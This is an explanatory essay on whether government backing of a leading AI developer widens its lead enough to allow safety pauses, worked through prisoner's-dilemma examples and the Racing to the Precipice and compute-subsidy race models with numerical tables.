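# Does state backing of a leading AI developer buy time for safety?

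## The claim and the steps it depends on

Frontier developers are the small number of companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, that build AI systems at or near the highest capability of the day. They compete to have the most capable system. They also spend staff time and computing power ("compute") on safety: testing a new system for dangerous abilities, guarding it against theft, and working on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to reliably do what people want. A developer that spends an extra three months on this work may find that a competitor has released a better system.

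Governments care which AI developer leads, for military and economic reasons. Some people argue that a government should back the leading developer, because a developer with a wide lead can slow down to make its systems safe without being overtaken. Others think such backing would leave less time for safety.

The *lead* is how far the leading developer is ahead of its nearest rival, in months of development or units of capability. *Slack* is the time or compute the leader can give to safety without losing first place. *State backing* is money, compute, contracts, guarantees, equity or legal favour that a government gives to one developer and not to its rivals. The *champion* is the developer that receives this backing, and the *sponsor* is the government, or the part of it, that gives the backing and can attach demands to it.

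For the claim to hold, four things have to be true:

1. Backing widens the champion's lead.
2. A wider lead eases the competitive pressure on the champion.
3. The champion spends the slack on safety and not on going further ahead.
4. The sponsor lets it.

One failure is enough to sink the claim. If each step had a 70 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, all four together would have a 24 percent chance. (They probably aren't independent, since a sponsor that wants a pause may pick its champion with that in mind.)

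### What its advocates argue

One version of the claim appeared in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Situational Awareness, a series of essays about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). The essay assumes that AI systems will at some point take over AI research and speed it up enormously. During that period, a developer might have to hold back for six months to get more assurance that its systems are safe, or move a large fraction of its compute from capability to alignment. It can do so only if it is far enough ahead. A country with a two-year lead could "cash in" part of it, but one with a two-month lead would have no margin and would almost certainly race. The essay treats an international treaty as fanciful because each side would have too much to gain from breaking it, so it presents the lead as the main hope.

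Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) makes the related argument that if American and Chinese developers are close, companies will feel pressure to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic estimates that American systems are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. It thinks that tighter export controls on chips, together with action against companies that copy American models by training on their outputs, could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic has an interest in these measures, which would hold back its competitors.

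Both arguments concern one country's lead over another. A government that backs one company also has to consider the other companies in the same country.

### Why a leader might choose to be careful

The claim is appealing because it doesn't require a virtuous leader. To see why, suppose two developers are exactly level and each can be careful or fast. With invented numbers, winning the race is worth 1 and losing it 0. A careful winner causes no disaster, but a fast winner causes one 20 percent of the time, and a disaster leaves both developers with 0. If both are careful, each wins half the time and can expect 0.5. If one switches to fast, it wins for certain and can expect 0.8, while the careful one gets nothing. If both are fast, each can expect 0.4.

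Each developer does better by going fast, whatever the other does. So both go fast and get 0.4 each, although both would prefer the 0.5 they would get if both were careful. This outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no participant gains by changing only its own. The situation is also a prisoner's dilemma, a term Axios applied to the AI companies in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Axios quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as allowing that the industry may have to turn to *pacing*, deliberately developing more slowly than is possible so that safety work (and in Altman's version, society) can keep up.

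If one of the two is so far ahead that its rival can't catch up even by cutting corners, the leader wins either way. It can expect 1 if it is careful and 0.8 if it is fast, so it chooses to be careful out of self-interest.

How much slack a leader needs depends on the *safety-performance trade-off*, the degree to which effort spent on capability makes a system harder to keep safe or takes resources from safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) gives driverless cars as an example of how the trade-off can be small, since customers are unlikely to buy them unless they are both capable and safe. Their makers have a commercial reason to be careful even in a close race. Where the trade-off is large, each gain in capability adds to the safety work still to do, and a champion that uses its backing to extend its lead will need more slack than before.

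### Forms of backing

Cash, whether as a grant or in exchange for shares, widens the lead only if the champion couldn't have raised it elsewhere. A developer that private investors are eager to fund may take the state's money in place of theirs. Compute widens the lead more directly, because chips and electricity are scarce and rivals can't rent a data centre that the state reserves for the champion. A contract brings revenue, but it also imposes deadlines and ties up staff. A guarantee makes borrowing cheaper, because the state will repay lenders if the champion can't. Legal favour includes permits, exemptions from rules, and permission to remove a rival by merging with it.

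The US government has recently combined several of these. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals announced since President Trump's second term began in which the government gets shares or warrants (rights to acquire shares later). Many also include loans and supply agreements. The largest semiconductor deal was an $8.9 billion investment in Intel for a 9.9 percent stake. Intel is a chipmaker, not a frontier developer, so the deal illustrates the instruments but does not test the claim.

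A government can also restrict a leading developer. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a Commerce Department order that required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest frontier models. The department cited national-security grounds but did not define them. A developer that relies on the state for money or compute presumably has less room to resist such an order.

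A developer can use most forms of state backing for either capability or safety. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a sponsor can make compute cheaper for a developer, but the developer decides how to divide it. Tying the money to safety works only if the condition covers everything the champion does. Suppose a champion uses 90 units of compute for capability and 10 for safety, and the sponsor adds 10 units for safety alone. The champion can run its existing safety work on the new units and move its own 10 to capability. Capability then gets 100 units and safety still gets 10, even though the champion has kept to the condition. To prevent this, the sponsor would have to require 20 units of safety work in total. Jensen and colleagues leave such contracts, in which a developer commits to a level of safety in return for cheaper compute, to future research.

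### The nearest rival sets the slack

A champion that is two months ahead of a domestic rival and six months ahead of a foreign one has two months of slack. If it pauses for longer than that, the domestic rival passes it, however far behind the foreign rival is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which the top team likewise considers only its lead over the second-ranked team when it decides how careful to be.

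The table follows this invented champion through several policies.

| What happens | Months ahead of domestic rival | Months ahead of foreign rival | Slack in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backing | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Export controls set the foreign rival back by a year | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| The sponsor gives compute to the champion alone, worth three months | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| The domestic rival merges into the champion | no rival | 6 | 6 |
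| The same merger, and the foreign state speeds up its own developer by four months | no rival | 2 | 2 |

The kind of export controls Anthropic wants would help every American developer equally. They may be good policy for other reasons, but in this example they triple the foreign gap without adding to the slack, because the domestic rival stays just as close. Removing the domestic rival triples the slack to six months, which is the existing foreign gap. Six months is an upper limit, because a champion that pauses that long ends up level with its foreign rival.

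*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, also separates the race between domestic developers from the race with a foreign rival. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks.) Forethought adds that a government can slow competition among its own developers by regulating them, which weakens the case for a champion. If a rule held both domestic developers to the same pace, they could, without merging, both take up to six months for safety before the foreign rival caught up with the leader.

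### What would make each step fail

Backing fails to widen the lead if it replaces private money or makes the backed developer slower. Forethought expects that pooling all Western compute would speed up a single project, but that more bureaucracy and less innovation might cancel the gain. Any burst of speed must also become a lead that rivals cannot quickly close. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls this the durable lead assumption in its critique of a different policy that also depends on it, removing safety rules in order to go faster. If a rival can steal a finished model or copy the ideas behind it, the sponsor has paid for the rival's progress as well as its own developer's.

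A wider lead doesn't ease the pressure if it is over the wrong rival, as with the export controls in the table, or if the champion doesn't know how far ahead it is. Developers keep much of their work secret, and a champion that is five months ahead but fears its lead is only one month will act on that fear. The lead can also be too short, as a five-month lead would be for the six-month delay that Situational Awareness considers.

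The third step is the easiest to take for granted. In the example of the two developers, the distant leader was careful because winning was worth the same whenever it happened. Suppose instead that arriving early makes the prize worth 1.3, through extra revenue, prestige or military use. Going fast then brings 0.8 × 1.3, or 1.04, against 1 for being careful, so the leader takes a 20 percent risk of disaster even though no rival is close. Any bonus above 25 percent has this effect. Jensen and colleagues attach the same caveat to their most favourable result, that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make the risk of disaster arbitrarily small. They note that this is not strictly true if developers value getting advanced AI sooner for its own sake.

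The last step fails if the sponsor has another use for the lead. The essay in Situational Awareness that proposes using the lead for safety also argues that a lead of a year or two could bring a decisive military advantage, and that even months could if takeoff is fast enough. If that is right, each month of pause gives up some of the advantage the sponsor backed the developer to gain.

### The case against backing

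Opponents have a stronger argument than that some step might fail. On their view, backing makes things worse than leaving the developers alone.

Sponsors want results by a deadline, and officials who win a large budget by promising to beat a foreign power can't easily explain to their legislature why the project has stopped. Forethought makes this point about a single Western project, where pausing at the crucial time might become politically harder even if the lead had grown. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) goes further, arguing that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of the technology if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable to them. The reply is that a sponsor can demand safety as well as speed, and *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes seven safety features for a project under the direct control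 of the US government. Listing such features doesn't settle whether a sponsor would insist on them late in a race, which depends on politics.

A foreign government that sees its competitor choose a champion may choose one too, and Forethought thinks the lead could then stay the same or even shrink. If both sides gain three months, the lead is unchanged, but both reach dangerous capabilities three months earlier, with three months less safety research done. The rival may also become more reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a laboratory game were more inclined to choose the unsafe option when they were behind. The rival developer could then cause a disaster even if the champion is careful. And if the sponsor deals with a domestic rival by merging it into the champion, the sponsor loses a competitor with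 the skill and motive to find faults in the champion's systems.

State protection also makes failure less damaging to the developer. In the earlier case of a leader with no rival in sight, if early arrival is worth only 10 percent more, going fast brings 0.88 and being careful brings 1, so the leader is careful. If a sponsor would rescue the leader after a failure, on terms worth 0.7 to the leader, going fast brings 0.88 plus a fifth of 0.7, which is 1.02. The leader now prefers the risk, although the technology and the race are unchanged. This applies to failures that a company can survive with help, such as ruinous lawsuits or a collapse in sales, but not to a catastrophe that also brings down the sponsor, because the sponsor could not then honor its guarantee.

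### Where the evidence bears

Formal race models from 2013 and 2023 test whether a wider gap eases the pressure on a leader, and the 2023 model also tests how a subsidised developer divides its compute. Models from 2026 add rivals that react when a leader slows down. The laboratory experiment tests whether people who are ahead take fewer risks. The record of bank guarantees is evidence on the third step because it shows what firms do once they are protected. The Manhattan Project, Apollo and Operation Warp Speed (the American programmes for the atomic bomb, the Moon landing and Covid-19 vaccines) test the first and last steps, which are whether state money produced a lead and whether the sponsor would accept a delay once it had one. For AI itself, the conduct of developers when they were ahead tests whether a leader uses its slack for safety, and the demands of governments on the developers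 they backed test whether a sponsor would allow it. Proposals for a single American project depend on all four steps.

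## A subsidy in the Racing to the Precipice model

The race model that Armstrong and colleagues published in 2013 has no government, but it does include how far ahead the leader is and how much its rivals would mind if it won, the two things that state backing seems most likely to change. Several later models extend its rules, including some from papers that dispute its conclusions.

### The rules of the race

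In the model, n teams compete to build the first transformative AI system. Each team's capability, c, stands for its talent, money and other resources, and is drawn at random from 0 to a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety precautions, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first.

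Only the winner's precautions matter after that. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if another team wins and that team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. *Enmity*, e, measures how bad a rival's success is, from 0 (no worse than winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

Capability and safety are measured in the same unit, because a team's score is its capability minus its safety. A lead of 0.2 is a fifth of the score that the leader would lose by taking full precautions. The maximum capability, µ, sets how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is 0.1, the weakest possible team can catch the strongest by giving up a tenth of full precautions. If µ is 10, giving up all precautions closes only a tenth of the gap.

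### How the lead determines safety

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and let Δ be the leader's capability minus the runner-up's. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing safety below s − Δ. The runner-up's AI then works with probability at most s − Δ, so its expected payoff from overtaking is at most s − Δ. If the runner-up stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, which is worth 1 − e to the runner-up, so its expected payoff is s(1 − e).

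The runner-up has no reason to overtake as long as

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which rearranges to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if its lead Δ is larger than e.

With e = 0.8 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75 percent. The runner-up could overtake only with safety below 0.05, and winning that way would be worth at most 0.05 to it. Staying behind is worth 0.25 × (1 − e), which is also 0.05. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) also derive the runner-up's choice in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Its safety is (1 − e)Δ/e, or 0.05, which makes its score equal to the leader's. The leader wins ties, but it would lose if it took any more precautions.

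When e = 1 the formula gives s = Δ, so the leader spends exactly its lead on safety. With lower enmity the leader can spend more than its lead, because the runner-up isn't willing to drop all its precautions to win.

The leader considers only the runner-up, but extra teams still increase the danger because they make it more likely that someone is close behind. With n teams, the average lead is µ/(n + 1), so if µ and e are both 0.8, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five.

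### Adding the subsidy

Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss subsidies, so the calculation below extends their formula and is not one of their results. Suppose a government gives the leader money or compute before the teams choose their precautions, and this raises the leader's capability. With e = 0.8, raising the lead from 0.2 to 0.5 raises safety from 0.25 to 0.625 and cuts the chance of disaster from 75 to 37.5 percent. A lead of 0.8 would bring total safety, so further backing would add nothing.

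This is the strongest case for state backing, and it assumes that enmity stays the same. A company that loses to a commercial competitor loses sales, but if the competitor has become the instrument of a hostile state, losing may look more like a military defeat. The table starts from a commercial race with e = 0.5 and gives the leader a subsidy worth 0.1.

| What happens | Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
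|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backing | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| The leader gets the subsidy and enmity stays the same | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| The subsidy also turns the race into a national one | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| The runner-up's government then matches the subsidy | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

In the third row, the lead is 50% larger than before the government stepped in, but the world is less safe. Until safety reaches its cap of 1, backing improves safety only if the lead grows by a larger factor than enmity does. Enmity doubled here, so the lead would have had to rise above 0.4.

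The same subsidy would do more for safety in a closer race. If the lead had started at 0.05, an extra 0.1 would have tripled it, and safety would have risen from 0.1 to 0.15 even though enmity doubled. The subsidy can do more harm when the leader is already far ahead. With a lead of 0.6 and enmity of 0.5, the leader is completely safe without help, but adding 0.1 to the lead and raising enmity to 1 reduces its safety to 0.7.

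A matching subsidy cancels the gain in the lead but not the extra enmity, which is why safety is lowest in the last row. If enmity had stayed at 0.5, matching would only have returned safety to 0.4. The model doesn't include calendar time, so it leaves out the harm from both sides reaching dangerous capabilities earlier.

The government could also back the wrong developer. If it mistakes the runner-up for the leader and gives the runner-up 0.2, the two developers are level and safety falls to 0. Any subsidy to the runner-up smaller than 0.4 leaves a narrower lead than the original 0.2.

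The e in Δ/e comes from the runner-up's decision whether to overtake, so it represents the runner-up's enmity, meaning how it regards a victory by the champion. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, which obscures whose enmity matters. A sponsor that wants a careful champion therefore has a reason to reassure the runner-up about what it would do with a victory.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds one kind of reassurance to the model. Under a windfall clause, developers promise in advance to donate a share of any enormous profits from AI. Losing is then less bad, because part of the winner's prize goes to causes that the loser also values. If every developer pledges half, and each regards the donations as 40 percent as bad as a disaster, effective enmity falls to 0.625 of its previous level. In the table's third row, that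 would raise safety from 0.3 to 0.48, which is better than with no backing at all. The clause's weakness is enforcement, since Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and break its promise. A foreign rival would also have to trust the champion's government.

### Announced and secret backing

Teams may not know how far ahead or behind they are. "Racing to the Precipice" finds that if each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1.

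With two teams, this is x/(1 + e). A team that trims its precautions slightly becomes a little more likely to win, and each extra win is worth se to it, the difference between winning and letting an equally careful rival win. But trimming also raises the risk of disaster in all the cases where the team would have won anyway. A highly capable team would usually have won anyway, so it has more to lose by trimming and takes more precautions than a weak team.

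The formula no longer includes the lead, because no team knows it. With two teams and e = 0.8, a team with a capability of 0.9 chooses safety of 0.5 whatever its rival's capability. If capabilities were public, it would choose safety of 0.125 against a rival at 0.8 and 0.75 against a rival at 0.3. Making capabilities public makes this team more careful only if its lead is above 0.4.

A government can reveal its champion's capability, its backing of the champion, or both. Each unit of subsidy adds more safety when capabilities are public. With two teams and enmity (e) of 0.8, an extra 0.1 of capability adds 0.125 to safety if capabilities are public but only 0.056 if they are private. Revealing the backing, however, may raise enmity. In a two-team race with private capabilities and e = 0.5, a champion with a capability of 0.8 has a safety of 0.53. A secret subsidy of 0.1 raises that to 0.6.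 If the government announces the subsidy and this raises enmity to 1, safety falls to 0.45, even if the champion's capability remains secret.

In the last of the three information cases, teams don't know their own capability, and they all choose the safety level s = µ/(en), capped at 1. A subsidy whose effect nobody can judge then changes who is likely to win but leaves precautions unchanged, unless it raises enmity, which lowers them. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI research was close to this case, since organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. The case fits frontier developers less naturally today, because they can test each other's released models.

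"Racing to the Precipice" is best known for concluding that information makes the race more dangerous. The race is safest when teams have no information, but whether private or public information is more dangerous depends on µ. With two teams, e = 0.8 and µ = 0.8, the average chance of disaster is 50 percent with no information, 70 percent with private information and 67 percent with public information. When µ is 3, the figures are 0, 12 and 24 percent. The model therefore doesn't support keeping a champion's progress secret as a general rule.

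Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with cases from the Cold War. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rapidly built missiles in response. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of the Sputnik satellite, in the same month as the boast, was real proof of Soviet capability, and the United States, which was close behind, hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without prompting its rivals to follow.

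These cases were chosen to illustrate the model, and one example of each kind can't test it. The missile case is still a useful warning for sponsors. A government that announces a huge budget for its champion tells rivals that they may be falling behind, but not by how much. In the private-information formula, teams that believe they are weak take the most risk.

### Objections to the model

Armstrong and colleagues called their model simple, and in the abstract of the 2016 journal version they made their practical advice conditional on its results holding in more realistic models. Only some of the results have held.

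Emery-Xu and colleagues object to the assumption that the highest score always wins, which they call strong. Their version adds luck, and a parameter called *decisiveness* sets how much a small advantage counts. If decisiveness is 5 and both teams take the same precautions, a team with a lead of 0.2 wins 73 percent of the time and one with a lead of 0.5 wins 92 percent. A subsidy then improves the champion's odds, but a less careful rival can still win. Teams also have less reason to cut corners, since doing so no longer guarantees victory, and across most of the values they examine the race is safer when decisiveness is lower. Their results match the 2013 formula as decisiveness becomes very large, so the formula fits best when the remaining steps are clear and the leading team will almost certainly finish first.

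The 2013 model counts only the winner's precautions, and its runner-up is always the less careful of the two. With e = 0.8 and a lead of 0.5, the runner-up's safety is 0.125 and the leader's is 0.625. When e = 1, the runner-up takes no precautions. This does no harm if the runner-up stops when it loses, but if it carries on and deploys its own system, the leader's caution protects the world much less. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the outcome too, risk rises, partly because each side benefits less from its own care.

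A wider lead may even provoke the runner-up. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a moderately hostile or weak laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise earlier work by Stafford and others as finding that a larger gap means more risk when enmity is high. That finding applies in conditions that national backing might create, and it contradicts Δ/e, where a larger lead always helps.

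Another simplification is that the teams choose their precautions only once. Armstrong and colleagues justify this by describing a process in which each team reduces its precautions a little in response to the others, until nobody gains by reducing them further. A real developer could become more careful as its systems become more dangerous, and it also earns money during the race. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race with many rounds, and in each round teams share the income from intermediate products in proportion to their speed. A leader that slows down therefore loses revenue even if nobody overtakes it. Other models, such as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), let firms pause and restart.

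The model assumes that safety only reduces a team's capability, which is too pessimistic where customers pay for reliable products. It also assumes that a team can always achieve total safety by giving up a fixed amount of capability, which is too optimistic where nobody yet knows how to make a system safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), point out that if development goes twice as fast, AI systems at each level of capability can help with safety research for only half as long. A subsidy that speeds up the champion could therefore increase the amount of capability a team must give up for total safety. A sponsor could instead fund research that reduces this amount, and publish it so that every team benefits. If the amount were halved, a lead of 0.2 with e = 0.8 would support safety of 0.5 instead of 0.25. Armstrong and colleagues similarly suggest steering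 research towards approaches where taking risks brings little advantage.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint about competing states, argues that a disaster could be far worse than losing and that the 2013 model doesn't allow for this. The criticism is weaker than it looks, because enmity (e) measures how far losing falls below winning as a fraction of how far a disaster does. If winning is worth 1, losing 0 and a disaster −3, then losing is 1 below winning and a disaster is 4 below, so e is 0.25, and a lead of 0.2 supports safety of 0.8.

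Their more important change is that each state must either pause completely or race with a 15 percent risk of disaster if it wins. With the same payoffs and the low level of luck in their first example, their formulas allow two stable outcomes for evenly matched states: both pause or both race. If one state leads by 0.2, it pauses whatever the other does. The laggard prefers to race, because it has a 38 percent chance of overtaking a leader that has paused. The overall chance of disaster is then about 6 percent, compared with 15 percent if both race and none if both pause. The lead therefore reduces the risk only if the two would have raced as equals.

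None of these changes adds a sponsor. The leader in the 2013 model cares about safety only because a disaster would deprive it of the prize, but it gains nothing from winning early or by a wide margin, so it uses all its slack for precautions. The model therefore assumes that the champion will use its slack for safety and that nobody will stop it, which are two of the four things the claim for backing has to establish. If a sponsor insisted on keeping a margin of 0.2 as insurance, then with a lead of 0.3 and e = 1 the champion would have only 0.1 left for safety, less than the 0.2 it had with no subsidy and the same enmity. The subsidy also automatically becomes capability, whereas in Jensen and colleagues' model the developer decides how to use it.

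## A model of compute subsidies to one developer

The race model that Jensen and colleagues published in 2023 includes an actor that can represent a sponsor. This actor sets the price of compute and can charge every developer the same or give one a discount. Each developer then decides how much compute to buy and how to divide it between performance and safety.

### How the developers choose

Performance, p, depends on the compute that a developer puts into it:

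p = B × (performance compute)^β

Safety, s, depends on safety compute, but also on performance:

s = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ p^θ

B and A describe how well a developer turns compute into performance and safety, and the exponents β and α describe how quickly each grows with compute. If β is 0.5, four times as much compute gives twice the performance. Jensen and colleagues chose this form because performance tended to grow this way in experiments on neural networks, though they had far less evidence about safety.

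θ is the strength of the safety-performance trade-off. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves safety unless the developer buys more safety compute. If θ is 0, performance makes no difference to safety, and if θ is negative, better systems are also easier to make safe.

In the 2013 model s was a probability, but here it is the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster. A developer with s = 4 has odds of 4 to 1, so its probability of avoiding a disaster is 4/5. In general, that probability is s/(1 + s).

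A developer's chance of winning, q, is its share of everyone's total performance. If it has twice the performance of its only rival, it wins two times in three. The winner gets a prize worth 1 and the losers get nothing. If there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and each developer also pays a cost, d. When any developer can cause the disaster, the expected payoff is

σq − (1 − σ)d − (cost of compute),

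where σ is the chance that no disaster happens. With two developers that are each 80 percent likely to avoid one, σ is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent. Jensen and colleagues also study a version in which only the winner can cause a disaster, and then σ would be 80 percent. That version fits a race in which the losers stop. If they carry on and deploy their own systems, the multiplied risk is the better description.

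### Cheaper compute for everyone

Jensen and colleagues find that if the developers are identical and all pay the same price for compute, lowering that price makes a disaster more likely when θ is greater than α/β and less likely when θ is smaller.

As a simple example, suppose the developers keep the same split between performance and safety. Let α and β both be 0.5, so the threshold for θ is 1, and suppose a price cut leads every developer to buy four times as much compute. Performance doubles. The extra safety compute would double the odds of safety on its own, but the higher performance divides those odds by 2^θ. The odds are therefore multiplied by 2 ÷ 2.83, or about 0.71, if θ is 1.5, and by 2 ÷ 1.41, or about 1.41, if θ is 0.5.

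A developer that started with 4 to 1 odds of avoiding disaster would have an 80 percent chance of avoiding it. That chance would fall to 74 percent with θ = 1.5 and rise to 85 percent with θ = 0.5. If there are two such developers and either can cause a disaster, the chance of a disaster starts at 36 percent. It rises to 45 percent with θ = 1.5 and falls to 28 percent with θ = 0.5.

Some governments already subsidise compute for many firms. According to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), Beijing's city government allocates 100 million yuan a year to compute subsidies for firms that provide large AI models, and a 500 million yuan programme in Shenzhen covers up to half of compute costs. Whether such programmes make AI safer depends, in this model, on θ, which is hard to observe. Jensen and colleagues mention an encouraging 2022 finding that helpful and harmless language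 models scaled similarly with model size. But the harmlessness of a 2022 chatbot is weak evidence about the cost of controlling much more capable systems.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that giving every firm more resources can either raise or lower the risk, but in its model the effect changes sign at a critical number of firms. This condition would be easier for a government to check than θ, since it can at least count the firms.

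### Small and very large discounts

Jensen and colleagues hold one developer's price for compute fixed and lower the other's. They show that a large enough discount can make the chance of disaster arbitrarily small. Unless θ is low, though, the chance of disaster rises at first as the discount grows. It approaches zero only as the favoured developer's price approaches zero.

The table illustrates how large the discount may have to be. Its figures were calculated from the model's equations using invented values and do not come from the paper. There are two developers, either of which can cause a disaster. The values are θ = 1.5, α = β = 0.5, A = 3, B = 1 and d = 0.1, and the full price of a unit of compute is 1.

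| Price the champion pays | Champion's chance of winning | Share of champion's compute spent on safety | Share of rival's compute spent on safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full price | 50% | 43% | 43% | 27.4% |
| Half | 56% | 50% | 41% | 28.0% |
| A tenth | 69% | 66% | 37% | 27.7% |
| A hundredth | 81% | 86% | 35% | 24.7% |
| A thousandth | 88% | 96% | 36% | 20.6% |
| Half, and the rival also pays half | 50% | 47% | 47% | 29.1% |

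When the subsidy halves the price of compute, the champion devotes a larger share of its compute to safety, as advocates of backing would hope. But it also buys more compute for performance, which makes its system about 30 percent more capable and therefore harder to keep safe. These two effects almost exactly cancel, so the champion is about as safe as before. The rival becomes slightly less safe, so the overall risk rises. The increase is small with these values, but the subsidy makes the race safer only once the discount passes 90 percent.

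At a hundredth of the full price, the champion uses about 55 times as much compute as it would have bought without help. If the sponsor pays the rest of the price, it spends about four times what winning is worth to the developer. That would be a much larger subsidy than Shenzhen's, but a government might still think it worthwhile, because a disaster would harm the public much more than it would harm the developers.

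The required discount is so large partly because performance grows slowly with compute. To have a 90 percent chance of winning against one rival, the champion needs nine times the rival's performance. With β = 0.5, that takes 81 times the rival's performance compute, and a 99 percent chance takes 9,801 times. If performance grew in proportion to compute (β = 1), the multiples would be only 9 and 99.

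### Why the champion relaxes and the rival doesn't

A developer gains most from extra performance when the race is close. If two developers are level, a 10 percent improvement raises either one's chance of winning by 2.4 percentage points. If the champion already has an 88 percent chance, the same improvement adds 1 point, and at 99 percent it adds less than a tenth of a point. The champion also has more to lose as it pulls ahead, because a disaster would take away a prize it was very likely to win. It therefore shifts toward safety, but it shifts fully only when the rival can hardly compete. A modest subsidy leaves the race close enough that extra performance is still worth pursuing.

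With a 12 percent chance of winning, the rival would raise that chance by about 1 percentage point if it improved its performance by 10 percent, the same gain as the champion's. But in a disaster the rival would lose only its expected prize plus the disaster cost, or 0.12 + 0.1 = 0.22, whereas the champion would lose 0.98. The rival therefore has less than a quarter of the champion's reason to be careful. In the table, the share of compute that the rival uses for safety falls from 43 to 35 percent before it begins to recover.

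The large-discount result also requires d to be greater than zero. If developers lost only the prize in a disaster, a rival with almost no chance of winning would have almost nothing to lose. The additional loss, d, gives it a reason to hold back even when it expects another developer to win.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) challenges this reliance on shared harm. In its model, firms choose when to invest and deploy, and the winner takes nearly everything. A catastrophe harms every firm equally whoever causes it, so the harm cancels out when a firm compares moving first with letting a rival move first, and making the catastrophe worse deters nobody. In Jensen and colleagues' model, d matters because a developer can lower the chance of disaster by spending more on safety or building a less capable system. If a trailing rival thinks somebody will deploy a dangerous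 system anyway, a sponsor should therefore be less confident that the rival will hold back.

### If the sponsor wants capability soon

Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the large-discount result holds strictly only if developers don't value performance for its own sake. In the model, performance affects who gets the prize but not its size.

A state sponsor can greatly increase the champion's reward for improving performance even if the rival gets no closer. Suppose the champion has a 99 percent chance of winning, and a 10 percent improvement in performance raises that chance by about 0.09 percentage points. If the sponsor also pays a bonus worth 1 percent of the prize for each such improvement, the reward for making one becomes about twelve times as large. A contract with capability milestones, or the expectation that the next budget depends on impressive results, would have a similar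 effect without an explicit bonus.

The sponsor in the model wants only to make the race safer and has no use for the AI system itself. The model's result of near-certain safety therefore doesn't apply to a defence ministry that wants to deploy the system early. Such a ministry could still improve safety, but it would have to pay for capability in a way that doesn't reward the developer it backs for finishing sooner. A fixed payment for a system that passes agreed safety tests, with no premium for early delivery, would come closer to the model's assumptions.

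### Choosing which developer to back

Sponsors that can't afford an enormous discount on compute have to choose more carefully which developer to back. Jensen and colleagues compare two developers, one of which is more productive, meaning that it gets more performance from the same compute. If both pay the same price for compute, the more productive developer will usually be ahead.

When any developer can cause a disaster, whether it is safer to help the weaker or the stronger developer depends on θ. If θ is low, both are willing to invest in safety, and the main danger is that the weaker one falls so far behind that it starts cutting corners, so helping the weaker one is safer. If θ is high, both are reluctant to spend on safety and a close race makes this worse. Helping the stronger one is then safer because it relieves some of the competitive pressure on that developer.

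When only the winner can cause a disaster, backing the more productive developer is better whenever θ is above −1. This range includes every case in which performance makes safety harder and many in which it makes safety easier. The case for backing the front-runner is therefore much stronger if the sponsor can be sure that the losers will stop.

"Better" here means better than giving the same subsidy to the other developer. Subsidizing neither may be better still. In the examples that Jensen and colleagues plot, one developer is twice as productive as the other and the subsidy halves the price of compute. Subsidizing the more productive developer is the best policy when θ is moderately high, but at higher values of θ it is best to subsidize neither.

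A sponsor might prefer to choose which developer to back by its attitude to safety. Jensen and colleagues model this attitude as a belief about A, the productivity of safety work. A cautious developer thinks safety takes a lot of compute, while a complacent one thinks it takes little. Suppose the true value of A is 10, but the complacent developer believes it is 40. If that developer stops its safety work when it thinks the odds of a safe outcome are 8 to 1 (89 percent), the real odds are 2 to 1 (67 percent).

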